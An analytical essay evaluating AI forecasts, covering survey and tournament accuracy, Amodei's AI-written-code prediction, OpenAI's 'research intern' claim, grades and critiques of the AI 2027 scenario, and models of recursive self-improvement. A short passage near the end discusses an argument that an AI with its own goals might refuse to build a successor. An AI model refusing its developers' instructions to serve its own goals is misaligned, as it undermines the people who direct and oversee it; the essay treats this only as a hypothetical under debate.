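In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrongly predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In April 2019 Elon Musk wrongly predicted that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road in 2020.

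These forecasts count as misses only if outsiders believed them, and purchases and grants don't show how likely people thought a promise was to be kept. Tesla had sold a "Full Self-Driving" option since 2016, so some customers had paid for the technology years in advance, but they may also have wanted the features that already worked. Similarly, a government can fund AI research without believing the researchers' dates.

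More recent failures have the same gap. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded predictions, includes three bold ones about that year:

- Musk predicted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human". The grade is "mostly false", with a note that AI's uneven abilities make the claim hard to evaluate.
- Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem. None did.
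- Victor Taelin offered to bet up to 100,000 that his own project would produce human-level AI, which he defined as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. It did not.

McLau gave his prediction a 40% chance of failing, so one failure is weak evidence that he was too optimistic. Taelin's prediction was the easiest to check because he named a test and invited doubters to bet against him. None of the three predictions shows how many outsiders were misled.

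Surveys record what people believe, but many of the forecast dates are decades away, so their accuracy can't be checked yet. In a 2022 survey by the group AI Impacts, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the group's 2023 survey, that date had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives a better record, because its organisers collected probabilities before the outcomes were known. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons took part. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 of its 172 questions that resolved first.

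Four of them were about AI benchmarks: competition mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU), reading comprehension (QuALITY), and a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached the gold-medal score in July 2025.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
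| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Anyone who treated a probability below 50% as a rejection would have wrongly rejected all four outcomes. One outcome that was given a 2.3% chance is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since such events should happen about once in 43 tries. Four unlikely outcomes together are stronger evidence. If the questions were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four came true, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But the same advances in language models drove all four results, so they were far from independent. If the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the chance would be as high as each group's lowest figure, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts.

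The domain experts were closer on AI, but they did worse on green technology, where both groups expected too much.

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

On all these questions, the superforecasters expected less progress than the experts. That made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. This looks more like general doubt about new technology than an ability to tell which technologies would advance. Buehler's student observers similarly added days to everyone's forecasts. But six questions are too few to be sure, and the AI experts and climate experts were different people. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and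 experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate.

### Fifteen hard programming problems

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of the imminent superintelligence that AI company leaders warn about. Disagreement among the experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half.

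In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of competitive programming problems. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported that the best model had solved none of the hard ones without external tools. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

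This was a clear underestimate, but by only a few problems. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the set had 15 hard problems. When the survey opened, the four best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. The median forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five.

With only 15 problems, luck can matter a good deal. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of them about 5% of the time. If ten such models each took the test independently, at least one would do so about 39% of the time. The highest of many scores therefore tends to overstate that model's true success rate. But the forecasters knew the question was about the best score, so they should have allowed for this.

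The timing of the result may also make the panel look worse than it is. A forecast of the best score by the end of 2026 can prove too low at any time, but it can't be shown to be too high until the year ends. Early results from such a panel therefore include underestimates but not overestimates. The same applies to the Olympiad question, which would have stayed open if no AI system had won gold.

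### A full set of forecasts for 2025

A survey by AI Digest avoids this problem because all its questions had the same deadline. AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares every median forecast with the outcome. The table lists the seven numerical questions.

| What people forecast | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
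|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
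| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters did well on mathematics and machine learning. Their forecast of a jump from 2% to 40% in one year was almost exactly right, though it might have sounded wildly optimistic. Outsiders can therefore sometimes recognise a bold forecast as realistic. The forecasters had some help from OpenAI's o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the software score to 72% around the time of the survey. They also had to forecast only one year ahead, while the tournament's participants had to forecast two or three.

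The respondents were also an unusual group. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Even so, they underestimated revenue by almost half, so their enthusiasm about AI did not make them too optimistic about everything. They did overestimate public concern by a factor of three.

Forecasters also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk from its models in three areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average squared error was 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time, although three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped that category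 from its ratings, as planners can do when they control the measure being forecast.

### How much code does AI write?

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...". Fortune (2025) reported at the time that technology leaders disagreed about how soon this would happen. It quoted the twelve-month forecast accurately in the article, but left out "may be" in a picture caption and presented the forecast as a plain prediction.

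Whether Amodei was right depends on whose code is counted, and which kinds. His prediction failed for the software industry as a whole. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* found that companies were using more AI-written code, but that the share was nowhere near 90%. After six months, The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction, and it gave an F. That grade is only an anecdote, because a chatbot has no special access to figures on who writes the world's code.

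*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, examines Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code, a little over seven months after he made it. It gives him the benefit of the doubt and considers only Anthropic. By then Amodei had told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but added that it held on many teams, "not uniformly". Based partly on conversations with employees, the paper estimates that AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic merged, meaning added to its shared programs. The share was probably closer to 90% if single-use scripts are included.

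The same company, in the same month, could have fulfilled Amodei's prediction or missed it by about 40 percentage points, depending on a definition he had not given. The author thinks most people would take him to mean merged code, and on that reading the prediction was probably false.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) later reports a firmer figure. Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, fourteen months after the promise, up from low single digits before February 2025. "More than 80%" could include 90%, but it doesn't establish that the share was that high.

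The Redwood author had also estimated that the 90% mark would take 9 to 15 months, and the May figure does not show whether that was also too early. An outsider who rejected Amodei's date was right, but one who concluded that AI would keep writing only a small part of Anthropic's code was badly wrong. Judging the forecast only as "realistic" or "over-optimistic" does not distinguish between these two sceptics.

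The Redwood author had predicted beforehand that the promise would fail, but had not published a full set of probabilities. Once the outcome was known, he guessed that he would have gained "a little over 1 bit" on Amodei, which means giving the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability Amodei gave it. He read Amodei's words as implying about a 65% chance of success within six months, and so a 35% chance of failure. His own probability of failure would then have been a little over 70%, which is a moderate level of doubt.

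Even a correct figure for the percentage of code written by AI may mislead people about how much AI contributes. The Redwood author guessed that having AI write 90% of the code would less than double engineers' productivity, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These claims can both be true, because engineers can merge eight times as much code without doing eight times as much useful work.

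### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. On September 6, 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had succeeded "according to our measurements". It used "intern" to mean a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

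The post gives considerable evidence that OpenAI's researchers use such systems heavily. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. The median researcher by use was spending the equivalent of more than $600 a day on agents. Researchers were also running more experiments each, though OpenAI notes that they had more computing power too.

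Success rates are better evidence than heavy use that the system can do an intern's job. OpenAI used another AI system to judge whether agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The success rate generally rose from January to July. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and those tasks are shorter than the ones in the definition, which take a few days.

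This doesn't contradict the claim, because an intern in OpenAI's sense works "under human direction", but it shows how little the definition rules out. The post sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how much help the system may have, so two outsiders with all of OpenAI's data could still disagree about whether the system qualifies.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had met the goal by its own metrics, and Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* also attributed the claim to the company. Neither could check the claim against OpenAI's internal records. It is also hard to know what outsiders expected beforehand. LEAP's caution about imminent superintelligence suggests that many would have been doubtful, but a person could doubt that superintelligence was imminent and still expect a capable research assistant.

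The original promise could not have settled the question even if everyone had trusted OpenAI. To make it checkable, the company could have sealed a set of research tasks in autumn 2025, stated a pass rate and a limit on human help, and asked an outside group to run the test a year later. OpenAI still has time to do this for its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Grading AI 2027

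*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is much more specific. It describes how AI might progress until the end of 2027, when AI systems that automate AI research lead to superintelligence, and gives dates and numbers for many of the steps. Its authors belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

*AI 2027* did not describe what all its co-authors considered the most likely future. In episode *50* of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety, co-author Eli Lifland says the timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for AI that can outperform the best human programmers was 2030. He also says that a vague forecast is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people more to examine. The scenario has dozens of details, so at least one was likely to be wrong, just as a plan with many fairly safe steps is likely to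 fail at one of them. It is therefore more useful to ask how far reality departs from the scenario.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project converted each numerical prediction into a pace, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it went half as fast. It concluded that overall progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace.

That number depends on how the predictions are combined. It is an average of category averages, used so that the 7 of 15 predictions about computing power would not dominate. Averaging the predictions directly would have given 75%, and taking their median 84%.

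The accuracy of individual predictions also varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the way. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Its valuation was predicted to reach $500 billion in June but did so in October.

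The same AI progress was on schedule against one version of a forecast and about a third too slow against another. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. This length had grown at 1.04 times the pace in the forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the graph the forecasters had originally shared, which contained an error.

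In August 2026 the group revised its grade in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), putting actual progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo used about 75%. AI progress may have sped up, but the group had also dropped old predictions from the list, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and with them the large shortfall on SWE-bench. The rise from 65% to 75% therefore can't count as a measurement of faster progress, though there is a case for judging a forecast by recent data.

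They also acknowledged other failures. The scenario predicted that China would bring its AI projects together under central direction by mid-2026, but the authors saw no sign of this. Their largest numerical error was about public attention to AI, on which a survey had shown no progress. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right, but anyone who misses a target can find a reason to prefer a different measure.

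The most important measure for the scenario is "uplift", which means how much AI speeds up the people who develop it. It is also one of the least objective, because the authors estimate it from surveys, a few experiments and their own judgment. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of them explains that uplift got a very low grade mainly because they had lowered their estimate of its starting level, and that he was unsure how best to account for this in the calculation.

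The outsiders who answered AI Digest's survey also overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, and they underestimated revenue by more than *AI 2027* did. Many of them shared the *AI 2027* authors' outlook, so they were hardly an independent check.

Because *AI 2027* gave numbers and dates, outsiders can recalculate its grades and argue about the weights, which they cannot do with the research intern forecast. Its main prediction is still unresolved. Its authors calculate that AI would be able to replace the leading company's human programmers by mid-2027 if progress runs at 75% of the scenario's pace, and by early 2028 at 60%. A grade of "somewhat slow" is therefore compatible with the main prediction coming true within a year or so of its date, or with progress stalling before AI reaches that level.

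### What a promise leaves out

Outsiders judging a company's AI forecast usually lack the most relevant facts. OpenAI published figures on how its researchers use agents only when it announced that it had met its goal. The AI Futures Project could not establish whether any company had completed a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025. Such secrecy can hide either a lack of progress or progress that makes a bold forecast reasonable.

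Companies also have reasons to exaggerate. The Redwood author points out that Anthropic benefits if people think its predictions came true and that AI is advancing quickly. But outsiders can make mistakes when they reason from companies' motives. Many of the survey respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at cyberattacks invites scrutiny. That was one reason the respondents' median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

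Vague criteria make this harder, since an outsider can't estimate the chance of an event without knowing what would count. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an outsider writes his own definition of "powerful AI" and then gives about a 6% chance to another of Anthropic's predictions, that such AI will exist by early 2027. His estimate can be scored later, but Anthropic could reasonably reply that it had meant something else.

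There is also no obvious reference class. Amodei's promise looks hopeless if an outsider compares it with earlier promises that gave dates for robotaxis and thinking machines, but it looks bold but possible next to the rise in benchmark scores since 2022. The spread of outcomes is then so wide that an early date is hard to rule out, as with the project that typically takes eight years.

Famous forecasts cannot make up for the missing evidence, because people remember them for how they turned out. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a forecast of AI up to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises it as almost entirely right. Some of its errors were too cautious, such as expecting AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, when it did so in 2022. The record is impressive, but the (praising) post's writer co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. And if 100 people had each published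 a forecast with a 5% chance of looking this good, about five would now seem prescient.

Scorecards written by others also have limits. *Situational Awareness* (2026), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, grades a 2024 essay of the same name that predicted human-level AI by 2027. Of eight major predictions, it marks three as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as open or too early to grade. It also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes the standard harder to adjust later. But marking a prediction as on track is itself a forecast, and the grader chose which predictions were major.

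The claims by Amodei, OpenAI and *AI 2027* drew attention partly because they were bold, so they can't be used to estimate how often AI companies' forecasts fail. Estimating that would require collecting every promise with a deadline from a set of companies, along with an outsider's estimate of how likely each was to be met, before the outcomes were known.

### What benchmark trends add

Unlike a promise, a benchmark trend gives outsiders a public series of past results. In the persuasion tournament, the typical forecaster failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it showed no sign of beating the rule either. This is partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that predicted no change also beat individuals,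 though it would have been useless for the AI benchmarks.

Epoch AI's review of the 2025 survey suggests that forecasters could have used trends better. Some people whose Cybench forecasts were too low had relied on a sense that the tasks were hard instead of extrapolating from past scores. Many did extrapolate revenue, assuming it would grow two to three times a year. They started from an outdated figure, but even tripling the correct one, about $6.4 billion, gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue actually grew by about 4.8 times. Extrapolation helps only if the trend continues, and forecasters still have to choose which past period to extrapolate from.

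That choice matters more over longer periods. The AI Futures Project's members disagree with other forecasters about whether the length of tasks AI can complete will keep growing at a steady exponential rate or faster, and the answer can greatly change the predicted dates. The project's members now prefer to extrapolate uplift because they find it easier to say how much uplift would amount to full automation of coding, although uplift is harder to measure.

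Benchmark scores can also rise without the change people care about. RE-Bench's research problems have clear goals and quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many things happening at once. Some people therefore expect rapid benchmark gains but still think human-level AI is decades away. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

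In the tournament, too, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost unrelated to how much danger they saw from AI by 2100, so short-term accuracy did not show whose long-term view to trust. The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

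## Can critics identify the steps that AI forecasts leave out?

Critics have found real gaps in AI forecasts, but they have also insisted on steps that AI developers turned out not to need. An AI forecast is a kind of plan, because its predicted date depends on a series of steps happening in time. A critic can dispute a step in the forecast or name one that is missing. The people who judged the pruned fault trees barely allowed for the missing branches, so critics of AI forecasts might also focus mostly on the steps that are included.

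### The Dartmouth proposal

The field of AI took its name from a research plan. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that ten people spend two months of 1956 working out how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could solve, and improve themselves. They divided the problem into seven parts:

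- computers, and programs that make full use of them
- the use of language
- networks of artificial neurons that form concepts
- a theory of how much calculation a problem needs
- self-improvement
- forming abstractions from sensory and other data
- randomness and creativity

They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of the goals by the end of the summer.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, think the plan was credible at the time. Its four organisers included a designer of early IBM computers and the founder of information theory, and they had divided the problem sensibly. But Armstrong and colleagues call the predictions very wrong, because every task was much harder than the organisers thought and none was complete by 2014. This is a little harsh, since the organisers promised only an advance, but they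 did badly underestimate the work.

Few headings were missing from the list. It had none for movement or for finding enough examples for a machine to learn from, but it included language, neural networks and self-improvement, which are central to today's forecasts. The larger problem was that some headings covered much more work than was apparent. Computers could already do calculations that only highly skilled people could do, so the organisers had no particular reason to suspect that understanding ordinary English would be far harder.

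They also wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of good programs, not a lack of machine capacity. The IBM 701, a leading computer of the time, had 73,728 bits of memory (about 9 kilobytes). Armstrong and colleagues point out that anyone who expected such machines to become intelligent was assuming that most of the human brain's processing was wasted. A reviewer who looked only for missing headings would have missed this assumption, because computers were the first item on the list.

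### A critic who was right about the gaps

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, noticed much of what the optimists had missed. In *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, he argued that human language is ambiguous, that context matters, and that people recognise objects partly through unconscious processes. He also took an outside view, arguing that AI researchers had repeatedly gone from early success to lofty claims and then to unexpected difficulties. Armstrong and colleagues consider his predictions astonishingly good for 1965, and often right for the right reasons.

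Computer scientists had little reason to believe him, because he was an outsider who contradicted the experts in a combative tone, and most such outsiders are wrong. Armstrong and colleagues say only that the experts should have admitted he might be right and watched whether the cycle of excitement and disappointment continued.

Dreyfus then overstated his case. He wrote that computers might be close to their limits, that no one could yet work directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run people would have to think of "non-digital automata". By 2014, digital computers could beat everyone at chess, translate most passages understandably and win at *Jeopardy!*, a quiz show full of ambiguous language. The difficulties he named were real, but researchers overcame many of them without non-digital machines.

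The optimists had made a similar mistake. The Dartmouth plan rested on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Such descriptions looked essential to both sides, but today's language models learn from large amounts of text instead, and nobody had to write down precise rules of language for them first.

Armstrong and colleagues find another example in John Searle's 1980 "Chinese room" argument that a program could answer questions in Chinese without understanding them. They infer from Searle's intuitions that a project using brain-like components should be more likely to produce human-like conversation than one using ordinary computers. In 2014 they thought it was too early to judge this inference. Language models running on digital chips have since become fluent, which counts against it. It is less clear that this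 counts against Searle, who said his argument put no limit on what a computer could do.

Dreyfus's claim was easy to check because "non-digital" has a fairly clear meaning. It is harder to check a claim that language models can't pass some test without a new kind of architecture. Developers have already given these models extra reasoning time and access to software tools. If such a system passes, the critic and a defender can disagree about whether those additions made it a new architecture or left it a language model. To make the claim testable, the critic would have to name the test, the date and the changes that would count as new.

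### The steps in *AI 2027*

Critics of *AI 2027* have objected to every stage of its scenario.

| Step in the scenario | Main objection |
|---|---|
| AI becomes a "superhuman coder" in March 2027 | There is little evidence for the curve behind the date |
| AI then automates AI research | AI may lack research judgment, or there may be too little computing power for experiments |
| Automated research speeds up progress and leads to superintelligence by the end of 2027 | The feedback may be too weak |
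| AI automates the economy within a year or two | Companies and institutions change slowly |

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who writes as titotal (2025), examined the calculations and code behind AI 2027's forecast of when a superhuman coder will arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI system that does the coding work of AI research far faster and more cheaply than people.

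The simpler of the forecasters' two methods extrapolates METR's measure of the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. That length starts at 15 minutes in 2025, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would need to handle tasks that take a person 10 years, while his colleague Nikola Jurkovic assumed 1.5 months. Each gave about a 40% chance to a "superexponential" curve, on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

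On that curve, the first *n* doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/(1 − 0.9) months. This total approaches 45 months as *n* grows but never exceeds it, so the curve implies that AI can handle tasks of any length within 45 months, whatever the starting point. The next table compares this curve with steady doubling, counting a year as 2,000 working hours.

| Starting task length and target | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
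|---|---|---|
| From 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| From 15 minutes to 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| From 15 nanoseconds to 1.5 months | 206 months | 45 months |

Lifland's target is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, but the faster curve reaches it only about 8 months later. When a Reddit user set the full simulation's starting point to 15 nanoseconds, the most common arrival date was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

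The argument for this curve is that each doubling of task length may require fewer new skills than the last. A person who can manage a one-month project may find a two-month project only slightly harder, while going from one day to two may be a bigger jump. titotal doubts this, especially for AI, because there are many more worked examples of short tasks to learn from than of long ones. Neither side has measured how much harder tasks become as they get longer.

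titotal also found that the model's "exponential" option was not exponential, because the forecasters added a further speed-up from AI helping with research. Run backwards, that adjustment implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made progress on algorithms 3% to 30% faster.

### Did titotal find missing steps?

Most of titotal's objections are about what the model contains, such as a curve, a parameter or a mislabelled graph. Even these were not easy to find. *The practical value of flawed models* was written by someone who had already worked with the simulation code and distrusted the superexponential curve, but had missed several of the problems titotal described.

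titotal does name some omissions, including the supply of data, economic growth, regulation, investment and the number of talented people at AI companies, but doesn't recommend adding them. METR's data had only 11 points, and titotal shows that two curves with three parameters each can fit them about equally well. One gives an infinite task length by 2030 and the other a few months. With so little data, every extra factor is another guess, and a forecaster can choose guesses that produce almost any date.

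The forecasters had tried to fill some gaps themselves. Their preferred method added time for things that benchmarks don't test, such as working on larger and more complex software. By titotal's account, their central estimates allowed about 18 months for growth in task length and about 24.5 months for the other steps, so more than half of the time went to steps for which they had no trend to extend. titotal objects that nobody can check such estimates, because they describe technology that doesn't exist yet.

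Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They accepted several corrections and awarded titotal a $500 bounty, but still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They argued that a forecaster can't test every important factor against data, and that leaving one out is also an assumption. Lifland's updated model had medians of 2029 and 2030 for the arrival of superhuman coders, but still gave a roughly 25% to 40% chance that they would arrive by the end of 2027. He thought the chance would stay above 10% even without the disputed curve. They thought the model was the least bad one available, and that publishing it allowed people like titotal to improve it.

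titotal's answer to this is that the least bad model may still be too weak to base decisions on. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the critique but argues that in several places it demands too close a match with past data. That seems fair for steps that have no past data, though a model that disagrees with its own authors' estimate of past progress has a more basic problem.

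Later results support titotal on one point. The forecasters publicised a graph that did not represent their model, as Lifland agreed, and METR's measure has since fallen well behind that graph, though not behind the model. The shape of the curve is still uncertain. Steady doubling from 15 minutes gives 4 hours after 18 months and the faster curve gives about 7, a difference that is easy to mistake for noise. After 36 months, they give 64 hours and about 10,000 hours.

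### Is the feedback strong enough?

Even a superhuman coder leads to superintelligence quickly only if automated research speeds up AI progress enough. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong this feedback has to be. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself, without more people or computer chips, if

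(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1.

Each of the three factors is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. If their product is less than 1, each round of improvement leads to a smaller one, and progress slows unless companies add more people or chips.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and estimate the effect of algorithms on it at about 6.5. The remaining factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity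 by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9% per point. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gain.

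This is the most precise version of the objection to *AI 2027*'s later steps, but its conclusion is sensitive to how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues cite several estimates of that rate. The table shows how the threshold changes when only that estimate varies.

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
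| 10 times | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the 9% would already be enough. But research effort may also have grown faster in the years this estimate covers, which would push the threshold back up. The gain per point also seems to be rising, so an average since early 2025 could understate the current effect. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calculation a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

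Several bottlenecks could still weaken the feedback. Suppose half the cost of training an AI model comes from a process that AI can speed up and half from one that it can't. Making the first process ten times as efficient would make training only 1.8 times as efficient overall, and no improvement to that process could more than double the overall efficiency. AI would then cause a burst of progress that fades, unless it also learned to improve the second process. Experiments could also be a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024.

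Another suspected bottleneck is judgment about which research to pursue. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Models released in 2025 made the better choice 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The company ran this comparison itself, and choosing a next step is easier than setting the direction of a research programme. But if the trend continues, research judgment may be another ability that critics wrongly expected AI to lack.

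*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that models of this kind neglect the time each trip around the loop takes. Growth can reach infinity at a particular date only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each round took three months and made AI ten times better, AI would improve 10,000-fold in a year, which is extraordinary but finite. The omission is a real flaw in the mathematics, but correcting it does little to reassure anyone worried about the next few years.

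Forecasts can also leave out motive. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* argues that an AI system with its own goals would have reason not to build a more capable successor, since it could not be sure that the successor would share those goals. But people are building AI despite facing the same problem. AI systems also already help develop their successors when companies tell them to, so AI self-improvement may not depend on what the systems want. The argument is stronger for future systems that can refuse.

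### From capability to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object mainly to the last step. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a new capability changes little until companies turn it into products, people learn to use them and organisations change how they work. This took decades with earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. A forecast that goes directly from a capable system to a transformed economy leaves those steps out.

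Some evidence supports the critics. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years.

The earlier steps take place inside AI companies, so slow adoption elsewhere doesn't necessarily delay them. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. In their basic model, only the narrow ones feed back into AI progress, so AI research could accelerate while most firms saw little change.

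AI companies need revenue or investors to pay for chips, and that money might run out if most firms gained nothing from AI. So far it has not, and the leading companies' revenue in 2025 grew much faster than the AI Digest respondents had forecast. Local opposition is a more direct obstacle. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

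### Multiplying the steps

A critic who has listed all these steps may want to combine their probabilities into one. If seven independent steps must all happen and each has an 80% chance, the chance of all seven happening is 0.8 to the 7th power, or about 21%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls a common misuse of this arithmetic the "multiple-stage fallacy". Someone divides an outcome into many steps, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them, which makes almost any outcome look unlikely. People who do this tend to forget that success at the early steps makes the later ones more likely, and that the outcome may come about in other ways.

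The opposing reply is that leaving out steps inflates confidence. Someone who thinks of only two of the seven steps would put the chance at 64%. Kahneman and Tversky illustrate the same point with a building that many small mishaps could delay.

The table shows how much each mistake matters.

| Situation, starting from seven steps at 80% | Chance of the outcome |
|---|---|
| The steps are independent | 21% |
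| The steps share a common cause | 37% |
| The steps all succeed or fail together | 80% |
| Each step has an independent substitute that works half the time | 48% |
| Two of the steps prove unnecessary | 33% |
| The list omits three more steps, also at 80% | 11% |

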